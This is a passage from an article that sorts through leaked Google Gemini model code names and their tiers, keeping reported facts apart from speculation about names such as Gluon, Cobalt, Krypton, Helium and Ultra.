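Knowing that a model is in the Pro category would still not help anyone choose between Neon and Carbon. Under the old names, Google generally recommended one current Pro model at a time. The leaked category already contains three released models, one of which is being phased out, and two that Google has not announced.

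The table separates what 自由時報 reports about the unreleased names from what people have guessed about them.

| Unreleased name | Category in the leaked code | What observers guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon | Flash-Lite | A fast, cheap model |
| Cobalt | Pro | Nothing specific |
| Krypton | Pro | Nothing specific |
| Ultra | "Other" | A new flagship to compete with Claude Fable |
| Helium | None reported | A fast, light model, perhaps already on Arena |

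Gluon is the only one of the scientific names that is not an element. A gluon is a massless particle that carries the strong force, which holds together the quarks inside protons and neutrons. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so a name for something smaller than Hydrogen would have to come from outside the periodic table. That may be why Google chose Gluon, but this is a guess.

The leak also gives some support to the theory about weight. Gluon is in the lowest category, Hydrogen is probably in the next one up, and every element reported under Pro is heavier than both. Cobalt has atomic number 27 and krypton 36. Weight might therefore separate the tiers without indicating any order within Pro. But this depends on a model that Google has not released and on an assumption about Hydrogen, and people easily find such patterns in a short list after the fact.

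If Google releases Cobalt or Krypton next, that will end the alphabetical order, since both come before Neon. So would Gluon or Helium.

### Helium and Ultra

The evidence for Helium is weaker than for the names in the code's categories. 自由時報, citing TestingCatalog, reports that a model labeled "gemini-4-carbon-high" recently appeared on Arena, and that some testers guessed it was actually a new lightweight model code-named Helium. They found that it answered quickly and did well at programming, interactive 3D scenes and visual design.

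The simplest explanation is that a model labelled Carbon is Carbon. According to 杨, Carbon at the high thinking level had been on Arena since 29 October, so the label was not unusual. The speed supports the testers' view, because Carbon is slow, but Google could also have been testing an update to Carbon or running it on less busy computers. The test names in the earlier case of the two falcons did not belong to any released model, so hiding Helium behind Carbon's name would have been a different practice.

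The name Ultra has attracted the most attention, but the leak reveals very little about it. The code puts it under "other", outside the three old tiers. It could be a model above Pro (as Ultra was in 2023), a special mode, or an entry connected with the AI Ultra plan. 自由時報 warns that there is not enough information to tell whether Ultra is a separate model, and no test results for it are public.

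Google could drop any of these names before a launch. It promised 3.5 Pro but never released it, and it has promised nothing about Gluon, Krypton, Cobalt, Helium or a Gemini 4 Ultra.
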